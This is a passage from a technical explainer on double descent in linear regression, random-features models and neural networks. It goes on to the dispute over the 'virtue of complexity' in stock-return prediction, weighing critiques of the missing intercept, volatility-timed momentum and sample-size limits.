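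Richards and colleagues, and Wu and Xu, report extra peaks in the risk curve beyond the threshold. Gabriel Mel and Surya Ganguli showed in 2021 that a covariance with several well-separated scales can produce one peak for each scale. Lin Chen and co-authors showed the same year that one can give the curve any number of peaks, at any chosen places, by choosing the distribution of each added feature.

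The risk can also peak below the threshold, and Xinyue Li and Rishi Sonthalia constructed least-squares examples where it does. Their examples must depart from the model used here, because with independent samples and a single full-rank covariance the risk rises all the way to γ = 1.

*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for where peaks occur when some samples carry no information about some directions. In the simplest case, the samples vary in only a share θ of the p directions and have zero variance in the rest, so the effective aspect ratio is θγ and the single peak moves to γ = 1/θ. In the example with variance 0.0001, by contrast, the peak at γ = 1 remains. Below the threshold, unpenalized least squares is unaffected by a feature's scale, so every feature counts equally unless its variance is exactly zero. Huang and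 colleagues leave the case of small but nonzero variances open.

With several groups of samples, bias and variance depend on how samples can be paired with directions in which they vary. Each sample and each direction is used at most once, and the pairing has as many pairs as possible. The fit is biased along any direction that some such pairing leaves out. Once those directions and the samples that vary in them are set aside, the variance is infinite if, for some set of the remaining directions, the number of remaining samples that vary in any of them equals the number of directions in the set.

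In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, two groups have n/2 samples each. Group 1 varies in 45% of the p directions by itself and in another 10% that it shares with group 2. Group 2 varies in the shared 10% and in another 20% by itself. The first peak occurs where the number of directions private to group 1 equals its number of samples, 0.45p = n/2, or γ = 1.11. Beyond that point, group 1's private directions use up all its samples, so group 2's samples must determine the shared directions. The second peak therefore occurs where the number of directions in which group 2 varies equals its number of samples, 0.3p = n/2, or γ = 1.67. When they raised group 2's private share to 35%, the two peaks merged, as the rule predicts. Replacing the Gaussian data with heavy-tailed data made almost no difference.

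Dependence between samples can have the same effect. In another simulation, Huang and colleagues started with 100 samples and made five copies of each, shuffling the features within small blocks. This is a simple form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies. The original data produced one peak, and the augmented data produced several.

They also pooled 9,920 real gene-expression samples with 9,920 samples from a generative network trained on them. The network's output varies in at most 1,024 directions, far fewer than the real data. With 6,144 features and artificial responses, the test error peaked at two different training sample sizes. The data don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so this experiment shows only that the pattern can also occur when those assumptions don't hold.

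The theorems apply to a ridge penalty that shrinks to zero as n grows. Huang and colleagues expect the same limits with no penalty but haven't proved it. If every sample's covariance has full rank and all the covariances have the same eigenvectors, the risk peaks only at γ = 1, however much the variances differ between samples. They conjecture that this also holds when the eigenvectors differ. In a simulation with three groups of 50 samples, each group with a differently rotated covariance, the risk peaked only at γ = 1.

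## Does the curve carry over to neural networks?

The results so far are for a fixed set of features. A neural network computes its features from the inputs using layers of weights, and training adjusts all the layers at once. Hastie and colleagues connect the two settings in three steps. A very wide network is nearly linear in its weights, its features act like Gaussian features with the same covariance, and gradient descent then finds the minimum-norm fit. Each step can fail, and the first fails whenever training changes the features substantially.

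### A wide network barely moves

Write f(z; θ) for the output of a network with inputs z and weights θ. If training moves the weights only a short distance β from their random starting values θ₀, then

f(z; θ₀ + β) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀)ᵀβ,

where ∇f holds the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. If the starting output is close to zero, this is a linear regression with features x = ∇f(z; θ₀) and coefficients β. There is one feature for each weight, so p is the number of weights. The model is still nonlinear in z.

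A small example shows why the weights of a wide network move so little. Suppose a network with one input z and m hidden units has the output (a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ)z/√m. All the weights start at +1 or −1, and the products aⱼwⱼ are +1 for half of the units and −1 for the rest, so the output starts at zero. To fit the response y = 1 at z = 1, the smallest change moves each weight by 1/(2√m), which is 0.05 with 100 units and 0.005 with 10,000. The weight vector moves the same total distance at any width, about 0.71, but in a wider network that distance is spread over more weights. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights depend on the weights, so they hardly change either.

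A neural network is in the lazy regime when it stays close to a linear model during training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach showed in 2018 that, under technical conditions, a network with more weights than samples can be scaled so that gradient training stays as close as desired to the linear model. Networks in ordinary use may not be scaled this way. Outside the lazy regime, the features change during training, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly change how an interpolating fit behaves.

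### Replacing the features with Gaussian ones

The second step is universality, the hypothesis that replacing the real features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance doesn't change the limiting risk. It fails for some data, such as the earlier example where a random factor multiplied each sample. Differences in contrast between images could have a similar effect on a network whose features grow in proportion to its inputs.

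Hastie and colleagues prove universality in one case. The inputs z are d independent standard Gaussian variables, and the features are x = φ(Wz), where W is a p × d matrix of independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/d and φ acts on each entry separately. For a standard Gaussian variable G, φ must satisfy E[φ(G)] = 0, E[φ(G)²] = 1 and E[Gφ(G)] = 0. The last condition means φ has no linear part. The absolute value, shifted and rescaled, meets all three conditions.

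They let n, p and d grow in proportion and then let the ridge penalty go to zero. For γ > 1, the variance, and the bias averaged over coefficient vectors with no preferred direction, tend to the same limits as for isotropic features with independent entries, even though the features here are far from independent. With 100 inputs and 1,000 features, for example, 100 random numbers determine all 1,000 features.

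The conditions on φ make the features nearly uncorrelated. The covariance of two features is a power series in the inner product of their weight vectors, and this inner product is typically of order 1/√d. Because φ has no constant or linear part, the series starts with the squared term, which is of order 1/d. In simulations with 200 samples and input dimension d between 100 and 400, the variance followed the predicted curve and depended on p/n but not on d.

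This theorem assumes that the response is a linear function of the network's features. Usually the response depends on the inputs in some other way, and the features can only approximate it.

### The solution that training finds

In the linearised model, gradient descent on the squared error finds the minimum-norm fit, as it does in linear regression. In practice, image classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss instead, which has no finite minimiser once the network can classify every training example correctly. The popular optimiser Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps need not stay in the row space of X. Many practitioners also stop training before the network interpolates.

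### Random features

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, solved a model in which the number of features p and the input dimension d vary separately. The model is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights stay fixed at their random starting values, so training sets only the p output weights. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the response is a linear function of them plus noise. They let p, d and the sample size n grow in proportion, then let the ridge penalty go to zero. They conjecture that exact interpolation has the same limiting risk.

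The result depends on the network's activation function through a number ζ². When the function is applied to a standard Gaussian variable, the output can be split into a constant, a linear part and a remainder, and ζ² is the variance of the linear part divided by the variance of the remainder. For the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, ζ² = π/(π − 2) ≈ 2.75.

The published formula is a ratio of long polynomials, but it simplifies. Let

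a(k) = ½[√(D² + 4/ζ²) − D], with D = k/d − 1 + 1/ζ².

This falls from 1 at k = 0 towards 0 as k grows. With γ = p/n as before, the limiting risk is

r²a(p) + (r²a(p) + σ²)·γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

R∞ + (r²a(n) + σ²)/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The first line is the misspecified formula again, because a(p) is the share of the signal that p random features cannot express. In the second line, R∞ is the risk of an extremely wide network, and the other term has the same form as the isotropic variance, with extra noise. The table uses 100 inputs, 300 samples and ReLU activations, and gives the risk as a share of the null risk.

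| Features | γ | No noise | SNR 4 | SNR 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 1.62 |
| 270 | 0.9 | 1.63 | 3.88 | 10.6 |
| 330 | 1.1 | 1.48 | 4.06 | 11.8 |
| 600 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | ∞ | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The curve peaks even without noise, because the part of the signal that the features can't express disturbs the fit as noise would. Unlike in the isotropic model, the bias therefore also goes to infinity at the threshold. Beyond the threshold, bias and variance both fall as the network widens, so the widest network is the best interpolator. At an SNR of 1, its risk is lower than that of predicting zero, which no interpolating fit achieves in the isotropic model. Added width doesn't dilute the signal, because the number of inputs stays the same.

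The risk can also peak as the sample size grows. With 300 features and an SNR of 4, the risk is 0.82 of the null risk at 150 samples, infinite at 300 and 0.54 at 600. For an extremely wide network, the risk falls from 0.26 of the null risk at 150 samples to 0.11 at 300.

### When interpolation is optimal

As the width goes to infinity, the network becomes equivalent to ridge regression on the d original inputs with a total penalty nλ of d/ζ². The remainder of the activation function produces this penalty, much as measurement noise did in the hidden-variable model. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation.

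As in the hidden-variable model, the best total penalty is d/SNR. Adding a positive penalty therefore makes the fit worse if the SNR is above ζ², while adding some penalty helps if it is below. For ReLU, this critical SNR is about 2.75, whatever the number of samples. The inequalities in Mei and Montanari's formal statement are reversed, but their text and plots give the correct direction.

In the example, at an SNR of 4, the wide interpolator's risk is 0.108 times the null risk, and the best possible shrinkage would give 0.106. At an SNR of 1, the two figures are 0.35 and 0.30.

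When p and n are proportional to d, random features learn only the linear part of the response. The nonlinear part adds its full variance to the risk and also counts as noise in the SNR. In simulations with 100 inputs and 300 samples, Mei and Montanari replaced the noise with a nonlinear term of equal variance and got nearly the same test errors. If the response is the product of two inputs, the SNR defined this way is zero, and increasing the width within this range does not help. A network that trains its first layer could adapt to such a product.

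### The 2019 experiments on trained networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same patterns in networks that do learn their features. They trained two kinds of convolutional network, one with five layers and the deeper ResNet18, on small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They also trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate from German to English and from English to French. They varied the size of each network by changing the width of its layers.

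To add label noise, they gave each training image a random wrong label with a fixed probability. The table shows where the test error peaked as model size or training time increased.

| Task | Network and optimiser | Model size, no added noise | Model size, 10–20% noise | Training time, no added noise | Training time, 10–20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, gradient descent | no peak | peak | no peak | peak |
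| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, Adam | peak | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | no peak | peak | no peak | peak |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | peak | peak | no peak | peak |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer, gradient descent | peak | not reported | no peak | not reported |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | peak | not reported | no peak | not reported |

The test error of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 levelled off near the threshold without added noise and peaked there with 5% noise. A peak over training time appeared only with added noise. In that case, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network began to fit its training data, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks had a U-shaped error over training time, and the error of small ones kept falling.

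More data could also hurt. For some transformer sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. The larger data set gave a lower loss at most sizes, but the loss peaked at a larger model size. In the five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, four times as much data did not help over a range of sizes.

These peaks move with the noise level and the training time, so the parameter count alone does not determine where they occur. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples that it can fit with almost no training error. They conjecture that increasing this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of samples, and may raise test error when the two are close. In linear regression without a penalty, this complexity is p, which gives the threshold γ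 = 1. The conjecture fits their experiments, but it is hard to refute because they chose the training-error cutoff of 10% by rule of thumb and do not define "well below" or "well above".

Two other findings match the linear theory. Letting five networks vote on each image helped most near the threshold, where variance is largest in that theory. Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, as a well-chosen ridge penalty does in the linear model. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where the error still peaked.

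### Label noise as a low SNR

Label noise plays the part of a low SNR, and we can put rough numbers on it. Code each CIFAR-10 label as ten zero-one variables, one for each class, and assume that the original labels are a fixed function of the image. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the signal's share of the variance is

ω = (1 − 10e/9)².

Label noise of 5% corresponds to an SNR of about 8.3, 10% to 3.8 and 20% to 1.5. The peak on CIFAR-10 grew as the SNR fell, as it does in every linear model above.

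The size of the effect does not carry over from the isotropic model to neural networks. At an SNR of 1.5, the model's best interpolating fit improves on the null risk by only 3%, while Nakkiran and colleagues describe large networks as fitting noisy labels and still predicting well. Models with a few strong directions, such as the hidden-variable model, match this behaviour better.

The peaks on clean CIFAR-100 and in translation show that a peak can occur without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the cause is misspecification, a mismatch between the model and the true pattern. In their thought experiment, a pseudorandom rule changes the labels. The task has no true noise, because an ideal classifier could undo the rule, but a network that can't work out the rule would show the same peak. This is consistent with the linear models, where the part of the signal the model misses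 enters the risk formula exactly as noise does.

*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also finds that label noise raises the peak and moves it towards larger models, but reports that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. Very wide networks trained on noisy labels can get worse again after the second descent, with as little as 20% noise. The isotropic risk also rises again when the SNR is above 1, although in that model the signal is being spread over more coefficients.

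### Language models

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how the error of language models or vision transformers changes with size. It suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, remove the peak.

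The amount of data offers a simpler explanation. In a 2022 study of scaling, Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 20 per parameter. Tokens in a text are not independent samples, so this isn't a true aspect ratio, but such a model is probably far below the interpolation threshold. The transformers that showed a peak in 2019 experiments were trained for 80,000 steps on at most 200,000 sentence pairs, and even they showed no peak when training stopped at the best time.

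Researchers are also studying double descent in generative models. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) uses it to compare autoregressive models, which produce one token at a time, with discrete diffusion models, which start from a corrupted sequence and repair it in steps. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines double descent in diffusion models.

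### What should count as a parameter?

Curth and colleagues argue that the horizontal axis of double descent plots combines two ways of adding parameters. They re-examined linear regression, as well as the decision tree and boosting experiments in the 2019 paper that named the pattern. A decision tree sorts the data into groups, or leaves, and can't have more leaves than samples. To add parameters beyond that point, the original experiment averaged more and more trees. As the trees gained leaves, test error either fell throughout or fell and then rose. As the number of trees grew, it only fell. The double descent appeared because the plot showed leaves being added first and then trees, and switching to adding trees earlier moved or removed the peak. In boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors, the same kind of switch produced the second descent.

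They then treat each method as a smoother, a rule whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training responses, and count the effective parameters it uses on unseen inputs. Plotted against this count, the curves become U-shaped again.

The isotropic model shows how this works. Ordinary regression with many samples has a variance of about σ²p/n, so a natural count of effective parameters is n times the variance divided by σ². Write v for this count per sample. Beyond the threshold v = 1/(γ − 1), and the risk becomes

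r²/(1 + v) + σ²v.

As γ grows from 1, the number of effective parameters per sample, v, falls from infinity to zero. With 200 samples, the fit uses 2,000 effective parameters at γ = 1.1, 200 at γ = 2 and about 22 at γ = 10. If the SNR is above 1, the risk is U-shaped in v, with its minimum at v = √SNR − 1. The second descent is the right side of this U, followed from right to left as γ grows.

The count does not explain every difference between the two regimes. It is 200 at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, but at an SNR of 4 the risk at γ = 0.5 is a third of the risk at γ = 2. Curth and colleagues also limit their claim to methods other than deep learning, and widening a neural network involves no visible switch from one procedure to another.

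Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the broader claim that double descent needs no new theory and is not unique to neural networks. A flexible model generalises well if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. Preferring the solution with the smallest norm is one example. Wilson suggests that as a neural network grows, solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights take up more of the space, so training finds them more easily.

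Older theory already covers this case, Wilson argues, because some bounds depend on how simple the chosen solution is and not on how many solutions the model could represent. If a trained classifier compresses to C bits, then with 95% probability its true error rate exceeds its training error rate by at most

√[(C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln 20)/(2n)].

With 50,000 training images and a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes, the bound on test error is 24 percentage points above the training error. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. In the second descent, larger networks fit the training data about equally well but compress further, so the bound falls as the network grows.

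A bound of this kind can track the second descent, but it does not predict the height of the peak from the SNR. Wilson's more intuitive explanation uses effective dimensionality, the sum of s/(s + α) over the eigenvalues s of the loss curvature, where α is a fixed constant. Wilson says that effective dimensionality rises up to the threshold and then falls, as it did in a ResNet18 and a linear model with weakly informative features. In the isotropic model it keeps rising past the threshold, because each added feature increases the nonzero eigenvalues. With 200 samples, α = 200 and XᵀX as the curvature, it is 76 at γ = 1 and 117 at γ = 2. The variance falls because of the same increase in the eigenvalues, so a falling effective dimensionality can't be the general cause of the second descent.

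*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also uses compression, but concludes that no existing framework has directly explained double descent in full generality. It gives a bound that separates possible contributions to the error, but not a tight risk formula for deep networks. Wilson accepts that deep networks are distinctive in learning their own representations. The linear approximation fails when they do this.

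## What happens when the signal is very weak, as in stock returns?

The best machine-learning forecasts of next month's stock market return explain only 1–2% of its variance, according to *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025). A rough model of this is a Wiener coefficient of ω = 0.01, or an SNR of about 0.0101. On isotropic features, an interpolating fit beats predicting zero only if the SNR exceeds 1, so this signal is about a hundred times too weak.

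If the response has variance 1, with 0.01 from the signal and 0.99 from noise, then with ten features per sample the interpolating fit misses nine tenths of the signal, which adds 0.009 to the risk. It also fits noise, which adds 0.99/9 = 0.11. The total risk is 0.119, about twelve times the 0.01 risk of predicting zero.

| γ | R² of the ridgeless fit | R² of the best ridge fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
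| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | −0.98 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | −0.99 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | −0.109 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | −0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −0.0010 | 0.0000001 |

Below the interpolation threshold, least squares beats predicting zero only with more than 100 samples per feature. With 15 predictors, that means more than 1,500 months of data, or 125 years. Above the threshold, R² rises slowly towards zero as the feature-to-sample ratio γ grows, but the signal contributes almost nothing to this rise. At γ = 10, R² is −0.109, and it would be −0.111 with no signal.

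### Judging forecasts by trading profits

Investors care about profit more than squared error. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) studies a market-timing strategy that holds f dollars of the stock market when the forecast of next month's return is f, and sells the market short when f is negative. Returns are measured above the safe interest rate. The strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

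The Sharpe ratio does not depend on the scale of the forecasts. Suppose a forecast f captures the whole signal, so its R² is 0.01. An analyst who uses 3f instead has an R² of 0.01 − 4·0.01 = −0.03. The strategy's average return and standard deviation both triple, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same.

Fitted noise also hurts the Sharpe ratio less than it hurts R². In the isotropic model with γ > 1, the strategy's average return is r²/γ, the signal that the fit captures. This is positive at any SNR, because fitted noise is as likely to push a bet in the right direction as in the wrong one, so it adds volatility without changing the average return. At γ = 10 and ω = 0.01, the ridgeless fit has an R² of −0.109 and the best ridge fit has a slightly positive R², but their annual Sharpe ratios are 0.010 and 0.011. An investor who knew β would have an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.34.

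However, a positive Sharpe ratio is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Stocks have returned more than cash on average, so a constant positive forecast makes money. Analysts therefore also regress the strategy's returns on the market's. The intercept, called alpha, is the average return that exposure to the market doesn't explain.

### The theorem

Kelly and colleagues assume that next month's return is an unknown smooth function of a few known variables, plus noise. They approximate this function with a linear regression on p nonlinear features of the variables, and prove that once p exceeds n, expected forecast accuracy and expected portfolio performance both rise with p. They conclude that analysts should use the largest model they can compute, and call this the virtue of complexity. Ridge shrinkage helps further, especially near γ = 1.

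The model is misspecified, and because the total signal stays fixed as the model grows, the missing signal shrinks as p rises. For a simple case, suppose the model uses p features chosen at random from 10,000 isotropic features that together carry a signal of 0.01, and the analyst has 1,000 months of data.

| Features used | Average return of the strategy | Volatility | Sharpe ratio per year | R² |
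|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.001 | −0.11 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.002 | −1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.003 | −1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.007 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.010 | −0.11 |

Beyond 1,000 features, both the Sharpe ratio and R² improve with every added feature, as the theorem implies. But even the largest model still has a higher squared error than predicting zero, and its Sharpe ratio is too small to matter.

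The critics discussed here dispute whether the proof applies to monthly returns and what the experiment on stock data shows, but not the proof itself. The proof assumes that the features have mean zero and are independent from one sample to the next, but predictors such as the dividend yield change slowly. It assumes that returns average zero, but stock returns are positive on average. It also assumes many samples, while the main experiment uses only 12 per fit.

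Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi (2025) changed another assumption, that the analyst measures the predictors without error. According to the Oxford-Man Institute's summary, the Sharpe ratio and R² fall as the noise in the predictors rises, steeply at first and then more slowly. If the analyst observes only some of the predictors, the portfolio performs best with a certain number of them, and adding more makes it worse. This result limits the theorem's scope, because the largest model is no longer always the best.

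The isotropic model reproduces the first part. If each feature has variance 1 and its measurement error has variance v, the measured features carry only 1/(1 + v) of the signal. With v = 1, a Wiener coefficient of 0.01 falls to 0.005. By contrast, most of the measurement noise averages out in the hidden-variable model.

### The experiment on stock returns

Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return of the US stock market between 1926 and 2020 using 15 standard variables, including the dividend yield, inflation, interest rates and the previous month's return. They turned these variables into random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums of the variables. An analyst can create any number of these features without adding information. This is a random-features model like Mei and Montanari's.

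Each month they fitted the model to the previous 12 months and forecast the next one. With up to 12,000 features, γ reached 1,000. Kelly's (2025) slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, show that the strategy's volatility spikes near γ = 1 and then falls, while its average return rises with the number of features. The most complex model had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 per year. Most of this was alpha, with a t-statistic of 2.9 (about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance). The 2022 paper reports a Sharpe ratio improvement of roughly 0.47 per year over holding the market. R² was substantially negative for the vast majority of models. The strategy mostly held stocks, and it cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample.

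In a companion paper, *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) reported that performance generally rises with the number of parameters in every asset class they studied, even with fewer than 20 observations.

The result is surprising because twelve noisy returns contain very little information. If returns were Gaussian and averaged zero, even an investor who knew the true function would need an ω of at least 0.0135 to reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. A model fitted to 12 months of returns should do far worse than that investor. So either the signal is much stronger than the 1–2% that forecasts have explained, or the profits have another source.

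### A weighted average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, locates that source in the arithmetic of the fit. For p > n, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the training returns:

forecast = x₀ᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The weights depend only on how similar the current feature vector is to each past one, and how similar the past ones are to each other. With many random Fourier features, scaled suitably, the similarity of two months is close to

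exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between their 15 predictor values. Since the predictors change slowly, the most similar months are the most recent ones, and the forecast gives them the most weight.

For example, with a training window of two months and a similarity of 0.5 between neighbouring months and 0.3 between months two apart, the forecast is 0.47 times last month's return plus 0.07 times the return before it. If the predictors become more volatile and the similarities drop to 0.2 and 0.05, the weights drop to 0.20 and 0.01. The strategy buys after recent gains (momentum) and makes smaller bets in volatile times. According to Nagel, this also explains why it sold before recessions, when the predictors tend to become more volatile.

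Nagel built this strategy directly by giving the past 12 returns linearly declining weights and dividing the result by the volatility of the predictors. Its positions were similar to the complex model's, it performed about as well out of sample, and it accounted for most of that model's alpha.

Nagel ran two further tests of whether the fit learns anything from its training data. The first added a simulated component to the actual returns, so that gains tended to reverse. A method that learned from the data should have begun to bet on reversals, or at least stopped betting on momentum. The ridgeless fit still gave positive weights to recent returns, and its alpha was negative. The second test replaced the predictors with artificial ones that kept their persistence and changing volatility but lost most of their information about returns. The alpha was nearly the same as with the original predictors.

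These tests examine the ridgeless fit on 12-month windows and do not challenge the theorem. Nagel accepts that the same method could find real patterns with decades of data.

Kelly and Malamud object that Nagel constructed the volatility-timed momentum benchmark after seeing the results. This is a fair point about whether an investor in 1930 could have known to use it. But it doesn't address the reversal test, which examines whether the fit extracted the pattern from its training data.

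### The missing intercept

Kelly and colleagues fitted their regressions without an intercept, the constant that allows for a nonzero average return. Daniel Buncic (2025) reran the experiment with an intercept. Buncic also averaged the forecasts from different random draws of the features before measuring performance, whereas the original study measured the performance of each draw and averaged the results. *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) reports that with both changes, performance no longer rose with complexity, and linear models with just the 15 original predictors did substantially better.

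Jonathan Berk had raised a related objection in 2023, arguing that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 separate strategies.

Kelly and Malamud answer both points. They argue that averaging many small models produces a large one. A thousand models with two features each use 2,000 features in total, so a low-complexity result from averaging them isn't for a simple model. *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), slides from Seoul National University, reports their reply that they leave out the intercept deliberately, to keep the model from picking up the well-known momentum effect. Models with an intercept correlate strongly with a momentum strategy.

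The dispute over averaging is partly about what to call a simple model, and at the largest sizes, averaging before or after gives nearly the same answer. The intercept matters more. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, compared regressions with and without an intercept, using 12,000 features and 12-month windows. In their benchmark, the bet equals the average of the last 12 returns, which is also the forecast of a regression with an intercept and no features. The table gives their results for 1931 to 2020.

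| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Correlation with the benchmark | t-statistic of alpha | t-statistic after also controlling for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Benchmark: average of last 12 returns | 0.43 | 1 | 2.70 | – |
| With intercept, ridgeless | 0.45 | 0.86 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| With intercept, λ = 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| No intercept, ridgeless | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
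| No intercept, λ = 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| No intercept, centred features, λ = 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

With an intercept, the complex model is nearly a copy of the benchmark and adds nothing significant to it. Without an intercept, the features can act as one. Many of them hardly change over 12 months, so a weighted sum of them is almost constant, and the fit can use it to match the average return. Subtracting each feature's mean prevents this, and the Sharpe ratio drops from 0.46 to 0.12 (last row).

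Kelly and Malamud defend the omission on the grounds that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, which average 0.16 with a t-statistic of 5.

The benchmark doesn't fully explain the original result. The no-intercept strategies have correlations of only 0.38 and 0.50 with the benchmark, and their remaining alphas have t-statistics of 1.88 and 1.81, just short of the usual significance level. Guo and colleagues' claim that the model's market-timing ability comes from the historical average is therefore too strong for these two strategies. Nagel's volatility timing could account for some of the remaining performance.

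The results since 1975 are less ambiguous. From 1975 to 2020, the no-intercept model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.39 at λ = 1,000, compared with 0.56 for the market, and its alpha was insignificant. The alphas of the benchmark and Nagel's volatility-timed momentum also disappeared.

### Double descent without a signal

Guo and colleagues also prove a result for the case where no feature has predictive power. The best ridge penalty is then infinite, since λ* = γ/SNR and the SNR is zero, and the best forecast is the historical average. The ridgeless risk is σ²/(γ − 1), so it still peaks at the threshold and then falls as the number of features grows. Their stock market curves have this shape at training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, and they lie above the error of the historical average throughout.

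(Guo and colleagues print the general bias term as r²γ/(γ − 1) instead of r²(γ − 1)/γ. The slip has no effect here, because the bias is zero when r² = 0.)

This shows that large models can beat medium-sized ones without having found a signal. It is consistent with the theorem of Kelly and colleagues, which compares large models with smaller ones.

To test whether the features carried a signal, Guo and colleagues replaced each window of features with a random window from another time and kept the returns unchanged. Over 100 repetitions, the model with an intercept had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.43, the same as with the matched features. Since the mismatched features can't predict anything, that performance must have come from the intercept.

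Guo and colleagues also let cross-validation choose the penalty, and it chose the largest one available in 48% of months. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each choice rested on the error in a single held-out month. Their results at 120 months are also less one-sided. With a small penalty, the alpha remained significant at the 5% level after controlling for the benchmark. They discount this because an investor could not have known which penalty to pick. With a cross-validated penalty, the t-statistic was 1.90, and shuffled features did better in about a quarter of the repetitions.

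### How much can twelve months teach?

Fallahgoul derives lower bounds on the sample size that any method needs to extract a weak signal reliably. For 12,000 features and a signal that explains 2–3% of the variance, the bound is more than 25 to 30 years of data. Fallahgoul concludes that success with 12 months of data must come from something simpler than learning a complex function.

Bounds like this usually concern the hardest function in a class, so they don't rule out success when the true function is easy. In the earlier examples with correlated features, learning a signal concentrated in a few strong directions took far fewer samples. The bound still makes it unlikely that a 12-month window is enough, and it is consistent with Nagel's finding that the training data barely mattered.

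Fallahgoul also shows that a routine step in the experiment, dividing each feature by its standard deviation within the training window, shifts the similarities away from the Gaussian formula. With 12,000 features and 12 months, the shift averages more than 40%. The forecast is still a weighted sum of 12 returns, but the theory of random Fourier features no longer describes the weights.

*Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly and Malamud, 2025) replies to critics and argues that their challenges have little bearing on either the theory or the evidence. It distinguishes nominal complexity, the number of features per sample, from effective complexity, which also takes shrinkage into account. Among the critics, Guo and colleagues make the same distinction and calculate that their cross-validated fits with 12,000 features typically have about 2.5 effective parameters, including the intercept.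 *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) notes that in the data, the benefits of adding features vanish beyond about 50 features per sample. This makes sense if random features soon capture all the information in 15 variables and 12 months of data.

Kelly and Malamud also stress "limits to learning", meaning that a poor forecast can coexist with a strong signal that the data are too few to reveal. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let L be the variance that a linear method adds by fitting noise, divided by σ². It depends only on the features, so an analyst can compute it without knowing the signal. Then

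true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L)/(1 + L).

In the example with ω = 0.01 and γ = 10, L is 1/9 and the out-of-sample R² is −0.109. The bound gives 0.0019, which is correct but only a fifth of the true value.

For US market returns, Chen and colleagues obtain a lower bound on predictability of at least 20%, although their out-of-sample R² is negative. With that much predictability, an investor who knew the function would earn a Sharpe ratio of 1.4 per year in the Gaussian model, almost three times that of the market. Their theorem lets the predictors behave in almost any way, but it requires noise that has constant variance and is independent of them. Stock returns have calm and turbulent periods, so the formula alone is not enough to support the 20% figure. The bound also implied that changes in the Treasury bill rate were 10% predictable, after allowing for the rate's own persistence, and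 the best nonlinear model did reach that figure.

### Exchange rates

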